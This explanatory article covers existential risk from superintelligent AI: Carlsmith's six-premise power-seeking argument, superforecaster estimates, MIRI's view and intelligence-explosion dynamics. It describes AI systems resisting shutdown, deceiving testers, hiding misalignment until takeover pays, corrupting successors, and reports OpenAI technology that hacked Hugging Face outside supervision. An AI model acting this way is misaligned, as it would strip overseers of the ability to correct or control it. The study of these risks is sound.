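# Why the transition to superintelligent AI might be an existential risk, and what that means for public policy

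## What superintelligence and existential risk mean

Existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility that machines far more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers and a few computer scientists. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed public warnings about the risk, and by 2026 governments were arguing about it. Many researchers reject the claim. Some expect AI to remain manageable, and others think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean.

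### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a collection of them, that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition requires both breadth and a wide margin, and a system can have one without the other. AlphaGo Zero, a program built by the company DeepMind, had the margin but could play only the board game Go. It began with no knowledge of the game and no records of human play, and after three days it was stronger than any human player, according to *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI.

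Human-level general AI could do almost any intellectual job, but only about as well as a competent person. Current general-purpose systems are much better than most people at some tasks and unreliable at others. MIRI expects this mixture in weaker systems but expects strong ones to be well outside the human range, so AI progress would not stop at human level.

Definitions vary slightly. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) adds the condition that the technology must be able to produce revolutionary advances in many sectors, much faster than such advances come today. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Neither definition requires the AI to be conscious, have a body or be malicious. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and a prominent voice on AI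 safety, stressed in September 2026 that the fear of extinction does not concern current systems. He rated human misuse of AI as the greater risk for the next year or two, Gulf News reported.

### Existential catastrophe

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to live with it, while a "terminal" one kills them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, and its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

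A global catastrophe is very great worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. He adds that calling such events endurable does not mean they are acceptable. *Calamity Theory*, in the chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, objects that genocide is by definition not an existential risk in this scheme, because it strikes one people and not the whole of humanity. That reading is accurate, and Bostrom himself classifies genocide as a local terminal harm. But the objection counts against him only if the scheme is meant to rank harms by moral horror, and he built it to sort them by whether humanity can recover.

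*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later divided existential catastrophes into four classes. These classes depend on the idea of "technological maturity", meaning levels of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Class | What happens | An example from Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | A superintelligence with badly chosen goals kills everyone |
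| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks further technology |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity in good order and loses everything later | Hostile extraterrestrials arrive |

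In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", whether through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that in ordinary use the term often means extinction alone. People who use the narrow sense can misunderstand those who use the wider one, and vice versa.

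Whether something counts as a "risk" in this sense depends on the evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people must act on the evidence they have. Similarly, calling superintelligence an existential risk means that nobody can yet reasonably rule out the catastrophe, not that it is likely.

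### Four test cases

Suppose a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity. That would be roughly 800 million people today, more than any war or plague on record has killed. It would be a global catastrophe but not, by itself, an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. It would become existential only if its aftermath prevented recovery. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a pandemic that leaves a much smaller population at subsistence level, after which advanced civilization never returns.

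Extinction is a clear case of existential catastrophe. To show what sets it apart, Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. To count as an existential catastrophe, extinction must be premature, since the universe will not support life forever. It must also end the whole line of intelligent life that began on Earth. If our descendants evolved into a different species, that would not necessarily be terrible. On some moral theories, extinction is not enormously bad. Greaves mentions views on which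 it is unclear that failing to create future people harms anyone, and views on which relieving suffering matters far more than creating happiness.

In the third case, a dictatorship takes over the whole world, perhaps without any deaths, and nobody can ever overthrow it. The decade-long Reich in Bostrom's example was endurable. This regime differs only in being permanent, which is enough to make it existential. Bostrom thought a small group might set up such a government if they controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals.

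Even a dictatorship of this kind could end, and Greaves uses one to test what "potential" means. In her example, the regime has about a 1% chance of falling. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, since a free future remains possible. She therefore prefers to work with expected value, the average of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100, life under the regime 5 and extinction 0, and that freedom was certain before the takeover. Afterwards the expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 6. The takeover has removed about 94 of the 100 points that extinction would have removed, so it counts as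 an existential catastrophe.

In the last case, people are healthy, rich and safe, but no vote, strike or rebellion can ever overturn what the machines decide. This is disempowerment, humanity's loss of effective say over its own future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists permanent disempowerment as a separate existential endpoint and states that it could coexist with biological survival and material prosperity.

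The matter is harder to settle under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. An outcome counts as flawed realization only if it captures no more than a small part of the value that was possible, and Bostrom concedes that deciding this takes a value judgement. The dystopias that Ord describes have "little or no value", which is hard to say of a world full of contented people. The answer also depends on who counts as "humanity". Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord, in a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, would include any new kinds of moral agent that we create. If the machines are such agents and flourish, "humanity" in this extended sense may not have lost control of anything. Greaves likewise allows that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if AI replaces our species, provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient.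 If they feel nothing, the future might be rich but, in Bostrom's word, "uninhabited" except for the humans who depend on them.

People who judge a future by the welfare in it may therefore see little wrong with the comfortable case. Others think that governing ourselves is part of what makes a human future good. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Such a project could end even if its former members lived well. A more cautious argument does not depend on valuing self-government for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that we may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so there is great option value in keeping the ability to recognize value and steer towards it. Humans who can never overrule the machines have given up that ability, and must hope that the machines will find any mistake in the arrangement.

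Better forecasts will not resolve these moral disagreements, which also affect the forecasts themselves. Two people with identical expectations about the future can give very different probabilities of existential catastrophe if only one of them counts the comfortable case as a catastrophe. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, asks scholars to state the moral assumptions in their risk analyses, and that request seems well justified here.

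### Why the claim concerns a transition

The transition is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to superintelligence and society adjusts to it. In the scenario Bostrom and colleagues describe, developers produce cheap, generally intelligent machines that can replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Early versions help to build better ones, other technologies also advance faster, and economic growth rises, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. They judge that the transition will carry "substantial, even existential, risks".

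One reason to expect the danger to be concentrated in the transition is that the risk should fall afterwards. Bostrom argues that a civilization that reaches technological maturity safely has fewer dangerous discoveries left to make and has superintelligent advice about the remaining hazards. Once it has settled beyond the Earth, no disaster on a single planet can destroy it. This argument assumes that the civilization's starting arrangements were sound. Bostrom also describes scenarios in which a civilization flourishes briefly at maturity and then decays because the way it got there left it split into rival factions.

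The first systems' goals, and the choices of whoever controls them, could therefore determine much of what follows, and people can still influence both. Ord stresses that the greatest risks come from human action and that human action can address them, but not through trial and error, because nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards. The transition could also be gradual. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a version in which institutions hand over one decision after another to AI until they have no realistic way to reverse course. People might not notice when they lost that chance.

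### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In an early illustration from 2002, Bostrom described a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This happens because the machine's goal leaves out nearly everything its makers cared about, not because it is hostile to anyone.

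Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. It is a graver worry than a misaligned system that people can switch off, which is a defective product. Control can also lapse temporarily. Gulf News reports that in 2026 OpenAI technology operating outside human supervision hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. OpenAI could still intervene in its own work. In August it halted training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls.

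Disempowerment can happen without any misaligned system if people delegate more and more decisions and lose the means to take them back. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, humans may still keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing a system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

### A short history

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He called the runaway result an "intelligence explosion". The idea stayed marginal for a long time. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, and placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, a nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. His book *Superintelligence*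 (2014) examined the subject at length and brought it to a large readership.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed it, including the heads of the top American laboratories, though it did not commit them to any particular measure. According to MIRI, the signatories included the three most cited living scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever.

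The signatories of an October 2025 call want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". Their stated concerns include extinction, economic obsolescence, disempowerment, and the loss of freedom and dignity. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities among the signatories at the launch. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, later reported almost 65,000 signatures, from people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. These numbers show how widely the worry has spread, but they are poor evidence on whether it is correct.

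In 2026 the dispute moved into legislatures, where proposals included bills to prohibit superintelligence. In July more than 1,000 technology employees, including the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked the American government to support a coordinated slowdown, according to Gulf News. The government remained firmly against global regulation that could stifle innovation, although national security concerns had delayed some releases. Sceptics replied that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, called numerical predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" and said the situation was controllable, but he also urged governments to regulate.

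Abbass's position illustrates that there are two separate questions: whether the claim is credible, and what it would change in public policy if it is credible. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. The claim's credibility depends on an argument with six premises, each open to dispute. Bostrom and colleagues addressed only the policy question. They assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century, and invited readers who found that assumption mistaken to treat the rest as an intellectual exercise.

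## The argument that humans could lose control, in six premises

The best-known full statement of the argument is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked as an analyst at a grant-making foundation, asked whether humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070, a date he chose because many of his readers, or their children, should live to see it. He divided the argument into six premises so that people who reject the conclusion can say which premise they reject.

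Carlsmith starts by observing that people have reshaped the planet because they plan, learn and cooperate better than other animals. He therefore describes creating agents that are much better than us at these things as "playing with fire". Some writers support this with the example of chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on human choices. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape many features of the machines they build.

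The danger he describes depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. By power, he means whatever helps many kinds of agent reach many kinds of goal. A capable agent whose objectives conflict with ours might resist being stopped, because it could not achieve its objectives afterward. This makes it different from a hazard like radioactive waste, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the people cleaning it up. An AI system that did not seek more power could still do a lot of harm with the power it already had, but people would have a much better chance of correcting the problem in time.

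### The kind of system in question

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which combine three properties.

The first is *advanced capability*. The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.

The second is *agentic planning*, which means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo plan in this sense, but thermostats do not. A program that writes a business plan on request does not either, unless it chooses its words to promote its own objectives.

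The third is *strategic awareness*. The system must plan with models that represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo could not, because its model covers only the board.

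This is a lower bar than superintelligence, because an APS system does not have to exceed humans at nearly everything. It can consist of many smaller programs working together, and it does not need long-term goals or the ability to modify itself. Carlsmith set the bar low on purpose and accepts that some APS systems would not be very threatening. In 2021 he thought existing AI lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both.

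### The premises and their probabilities

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The third column gives the running product of these probabilities. "Inputs" are whatever a system encounters in use, including instructions, data and situations.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability (2021) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
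| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy, at least superficially | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for instance causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
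| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith barely defends the first figure, which is a forecast, and invites readers to substitute their own. On incentives, he expects many valuable jobs to require planning and an understanding of the wider world. His 20% doubt comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do these jobs instead. He is wary of assuming that a machine needs an ability just because the task seems to require it.

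He found premise 3 especially hard to judge. Current methods select systems by their measured behaviour, and developers neither directly control nor fully understand the objectives that result. But a system counts as aligned under this premise if it behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, even if it would be unsafe in other imaginable ones, and training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that. The premise also requires the dangerous systems to look attractive enough to deploy. That could happen because a system deceives its testers, or because its owners overrate their control over it or fear losing to a competitor.

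Premise 4 then becomes fairly likely, since some developers are less careful than others and put pressure on the rest. But smaller failures might come first as warnings, and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, so premise 5 is a very large further step. Carlsmith says the world might respond to a disaster on that scale with product recalls, new laws or international bans, and notes that countries have held back from human cloning and cut their use of nuclear power after accidents. These responses could fail if AI improves very quickly or safer designs are too expensive. A misaligned system might also behave well for years, until open resistance was worth the risk.

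The last premise depends on the moral questions about disempowerment discussed above. Carlsmith admits that he had not thought about it much. He is concerned with power that machines take without permission, and leaves open whether humanity should one day choose to share power with them.

### How the product behaves

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit every premise, and he called the estimate unstable. With low and high guesses for each premise, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. All these figures predate several years of rapid progress, and premise 1 in particular needs a new estimate.

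Someone who is 90% sure of every premise should be only 53% sure of the conclusion, because multiplying six probabilities of 0.9 gives 0.53. Halving the probability of any one premise halves the result. If premise 3 were 20% likely instead of 40%, the total would fall to 2.6%. Small disagreements about the premises also compound. Two people who differ by 15 points on every premise, one giving each 61% and the other 46%, would arrive at 5% and 1% for the conclusion.

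*Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report, illustrates the effect with a simulation. Its author drew six random probabilities between 10% and 90%, multiplied them, and repeated this 100,000 times. Most of the products were below 5%, and the average was between 1% and 2%. Someone who knew nothing about AI and guessed at every premise would therefore usually report a low risk. The author's own considered estimates, several only modestly higher than Carlsmith's, gave about 14%.

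### The dispute over multiplying steps

Critics of this method say that dividing a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each one, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. By late March Trump had passed four. Even chances at the remaining two would have given him only a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

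Yudkowsky's main explanation, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people do not really imagine the earlier stages coming true. Once Trump had won the early contests, he was a stronger candidate than the one Silver had pictured in August. Forecasters could make the same mistake with AI. If premise 4 is true, people have already ignored or mishandled whatever warnings they received, so a forecaster who pictures today's institutions at their best will give premise 5 too low a probability.

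Carlsmith knew of this objection and two others. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. And the conclusion can be true even if one of the premises is false, for example if a laboratory accidentally releases a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy. If the individual numbers are right, his total is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises, and again with every premise negated. All the versions gave about 5%, but he had deliberately made the numbers consistent, so their agreement is little evidence that the estimate is right.

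Nate Soares of MIRI has a more basic objection, which is that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the three-premise version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and thought even that was too low. The failure of any one premise in the table is enough to stop the catastrophe, but a premise may fail only if people do several difficult things. For premise 5 to be false, someone might have to notice the misaligned systems, persuade governments to act, shut down every copy, and stop other developers from repeating the mistake.

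Sceptics answer that some conclusions do depend on many steps, and that the argument can fail at each one. They think a shorter version only hides the weak steps inside longer ones. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the usual reasoning, which starts from the claim that superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument. In a review of Carlsmith's report some years earlier, Thorstad gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and the whole argument 0.00002%.

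Critics of long chains can also make the reverse mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies the same reasoning to arguments that list many separate routes to a single outcome. Six independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 26% chance that at least one of them happens. At 10% each, the chance is 47%. A person who lists many ways for AI to go wrong and slightly overrates each one will therefore substantially overestimate the total risk, which is the opposite of Silver's error.

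Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier premises being true, but the critics have shown that people are bad at estimating such probabilities. The six premises are therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for calculating an overall probability, and a group of professional forecasters later used them that way.

### What the superforecasters thought

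Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment to have his report reviewed by a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Their estimates of the risk were well below his, even though the foundation had an obvious interest in the result because it was paying for a review of its own analyst's work.

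In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, independently rated each premise. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's final forecasts. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares the results with his original estimates.

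| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Failures costing over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the first half of the argument was more likely to hold than Carlsmith did, and the second half much less likely. Their medians for premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their medians for premises 4 to 6 multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They thought it fairly likely that people would be strongly tempted to build systems that seek power, but they did not expect the damage to grow beyond human control.

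The largest proportional gap is on premise 5, which the forecasters thought was about one-eighth as likely as Carlsmith did. This premise concerns an unprecedented event, so a good record of forecasting elections and wars may be weak evidence of their accuracy here. Carlsmith notes that premise 6, whether permanent disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, is largely an ethical question, and he saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it. Their median answer was 40%, but their first-round answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, which suggests that they were not all answering the same question.

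The review also offers some evidence on the dispute over the argument's form. The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the whole was 1%, five times as high. The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky's objection implies. This evidence is weak because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products, even if every forecaster is consistent. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming AGI exists by 2070. That question covers more routes to catastrophe and a much longer period.

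Carlsmith changed his mind only a little, because the written reviews had not persuaded him and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did. But he conceded that the result made him somewhat more sceptical of his own judgement, since higher estimates from the superforecasters would have made him more confident.

### The case that catastrophe is the default

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and think only something unusual would prevent it. In a position paper with the same overall structure, their institute, MIRI, argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong goals, and that building such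 a system would be lethally dangerous.

This argument is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so it does not need Carlsmith's premises about feasibility and incentives. Under this argument, each remaining step is close to certain: the system will have goals its makers did not intend, it will act on them against human interests, humans will lose, and humanity will go extinct. In the three-premise version, Soares's figures imply a 90% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then, and Carlsmith's imply 7%.

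Much of the difference comes from how they imagine a failure. Carlsmith separates a trillion-dollar disaster from permanent disempowerment because he can picture people containing the first and learning from it. Soares thinks mainly about decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to let one actor dominate all others. He expects dangerous abilities to arrive in jumps. In his view, an AI that understood 90% of what it needed to build lethal microscopic machines would not have a weapon 90% as deadly, but it could kill everyone once it understood the rest. An AI would then have only a narrow range of ability in which it could do enormous damage and still leave people able to correct it, so premises 4 and 5 almost merge into one.

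Carlsmith replied that technologies usually improve step by step. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years more work. He also found it harder to describe a convincing takeover without microscopic machines, engineered biology or nearly unlimited hacking. Soares thought those abilities would easily be enough for a takeover, and mentioned others, such as directly manipulating human minds.

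If abilities arrive gradually, people would have time to see smaller failures and respond to them, which removes one of the main reasons to think catastrophe is nearly certain. Soares would still be pessimistic, because he doubts that governments and companies would respond well even to clear warnings. But he would give much better odds of avoiding catastrophe if AGI arrived after 2070, and MIRI maintains that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert it.

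## Whether AI will far surpass humans, and how fast

Carlsmith's first premise, that advanced planning systems will become feasible by 2070, raises three questions that need different evidence: whether superintelligence is possible, whether it is coming soon, and whether it will arrive abruptly. In an abrupt arrival, AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or a few years. How soon superintelligence arrives doesn't determine how abruptly, so it could be close and still develop gradually.

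Abruptness matters most for public policy because it determines how much time institutions have to react. Legislatures take years to pass laws, and regulators usually learn from accidents. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that rapid self-improvement would probably speed up progress in AI abilities more than progress in safety research or public understanding. Each new model would be a bigger jump, so people would have less chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful models. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals could become far more capable than them, and one misaligned system might deliberately corrupt all its successors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI able to replace human researchers would compress decades of scientific progress into years or months. Governments would then have to handle many new technologies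 at once.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines than people can would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) summarises a later, more careful version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. If one AI system can build a slightly more capable one, and that system can do the same, then enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis", the assumption that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system.

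Repeated self-improvement may not produce an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh imagines that each improvement is half the size of the last. A system that starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, can go on improving forever without reaching 200. Bostrom described progress as depending on how much effort goes into improving a system relative to the system's resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that resistance, like effort, may rise with intelligence. If both rise at the same rate, the system gains about the same amount each year and there is no explosion. The paper concedes that this objection is not decisive, because nobody has shown that resistance does rise that quickly.

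### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Economists have a standard way to describe this contest, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI, it says that

growth rate of software = k × R^a × S^(−b)

S is the level of software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps, and it is usually at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms have already raised S enough to cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor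 of about 700 in seven years.

If the number of human researchers stays fixed, growth slows because S rises and R does not. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate then depends on S^(a−b), so progress accelerates if *a* is greater than *b* and slows if *a* is less than *b*.

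The table works through one case of each kind. The exponents are invented, and the first doubling of software takes a year in both.

| | Accelerating: a = 1, b = 0.5 | Fading: a = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 48 months |
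| Time for ten doublings | 3.3 years | 75 years |

After two years, the software is about six times better in the accelerating case and about three times better in the fading one. A regulator with imperfect measurements might struggle to tell the two cases apart at that point. After 40 months, the software is about 1,800 times better in the accelerating case and about six times better in the fading one.

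The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 41 months, which no real process can do. Ord shows that infinite growth would require the time for each round of improvement to fall towards zero, but developers need time to train and test each new model. If a round always takes at least a few weeks, growth stays finite, though it could still be extremely fast. Suppose that each round takes six months and adds the square of the current level. A system that starts at 2 would go to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in two years. The time each round takes is therefore worth watching, and Ord thinks that researchers have neglected it.

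### How fast AI has been improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on figures that METR revised in 2026, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The commentary forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because part of the recent growth came from a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward.

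The measure has since become much less useful for the most capable models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and it has few that are long enough. Long tasks are expensive to add because someone has to estimate how long people take to do them. The latest scores show that the best models can do a day or more of some kinds of software work, but they don't show how much more.

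AI developers have their own measures of how AI contributes to their work. Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. According to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, and its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August.

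Most of these figures measure how much AI the companies use, and a company can use ten times as much AI without making ten times as many discoveries. Staff surveys are not much better as evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge their own productivity gains.

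### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the work and found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though humans still directed the research, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

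Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing this evidence would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

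Sceptics also suspect that spending explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. But companies also use chips for experiments and to run their AI researchers, so extra spending on these uses could still explain part of the acceleration. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to train for and score.

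Even so, this is much better evidence than staff surveys, and it raised expectations among people who follow the subject closely. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, added that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

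### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

In September, Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer whether progress will compound. AI does only part of the research today, so they do not assume that *R* doubles whenever *S* does. If a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by *e*%, progress accelerates without outside help when *a* × *e* is greater than *b*. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which suggests that *a* and *b* are about equal. The answer therefore depends on whether *e* is above 1.

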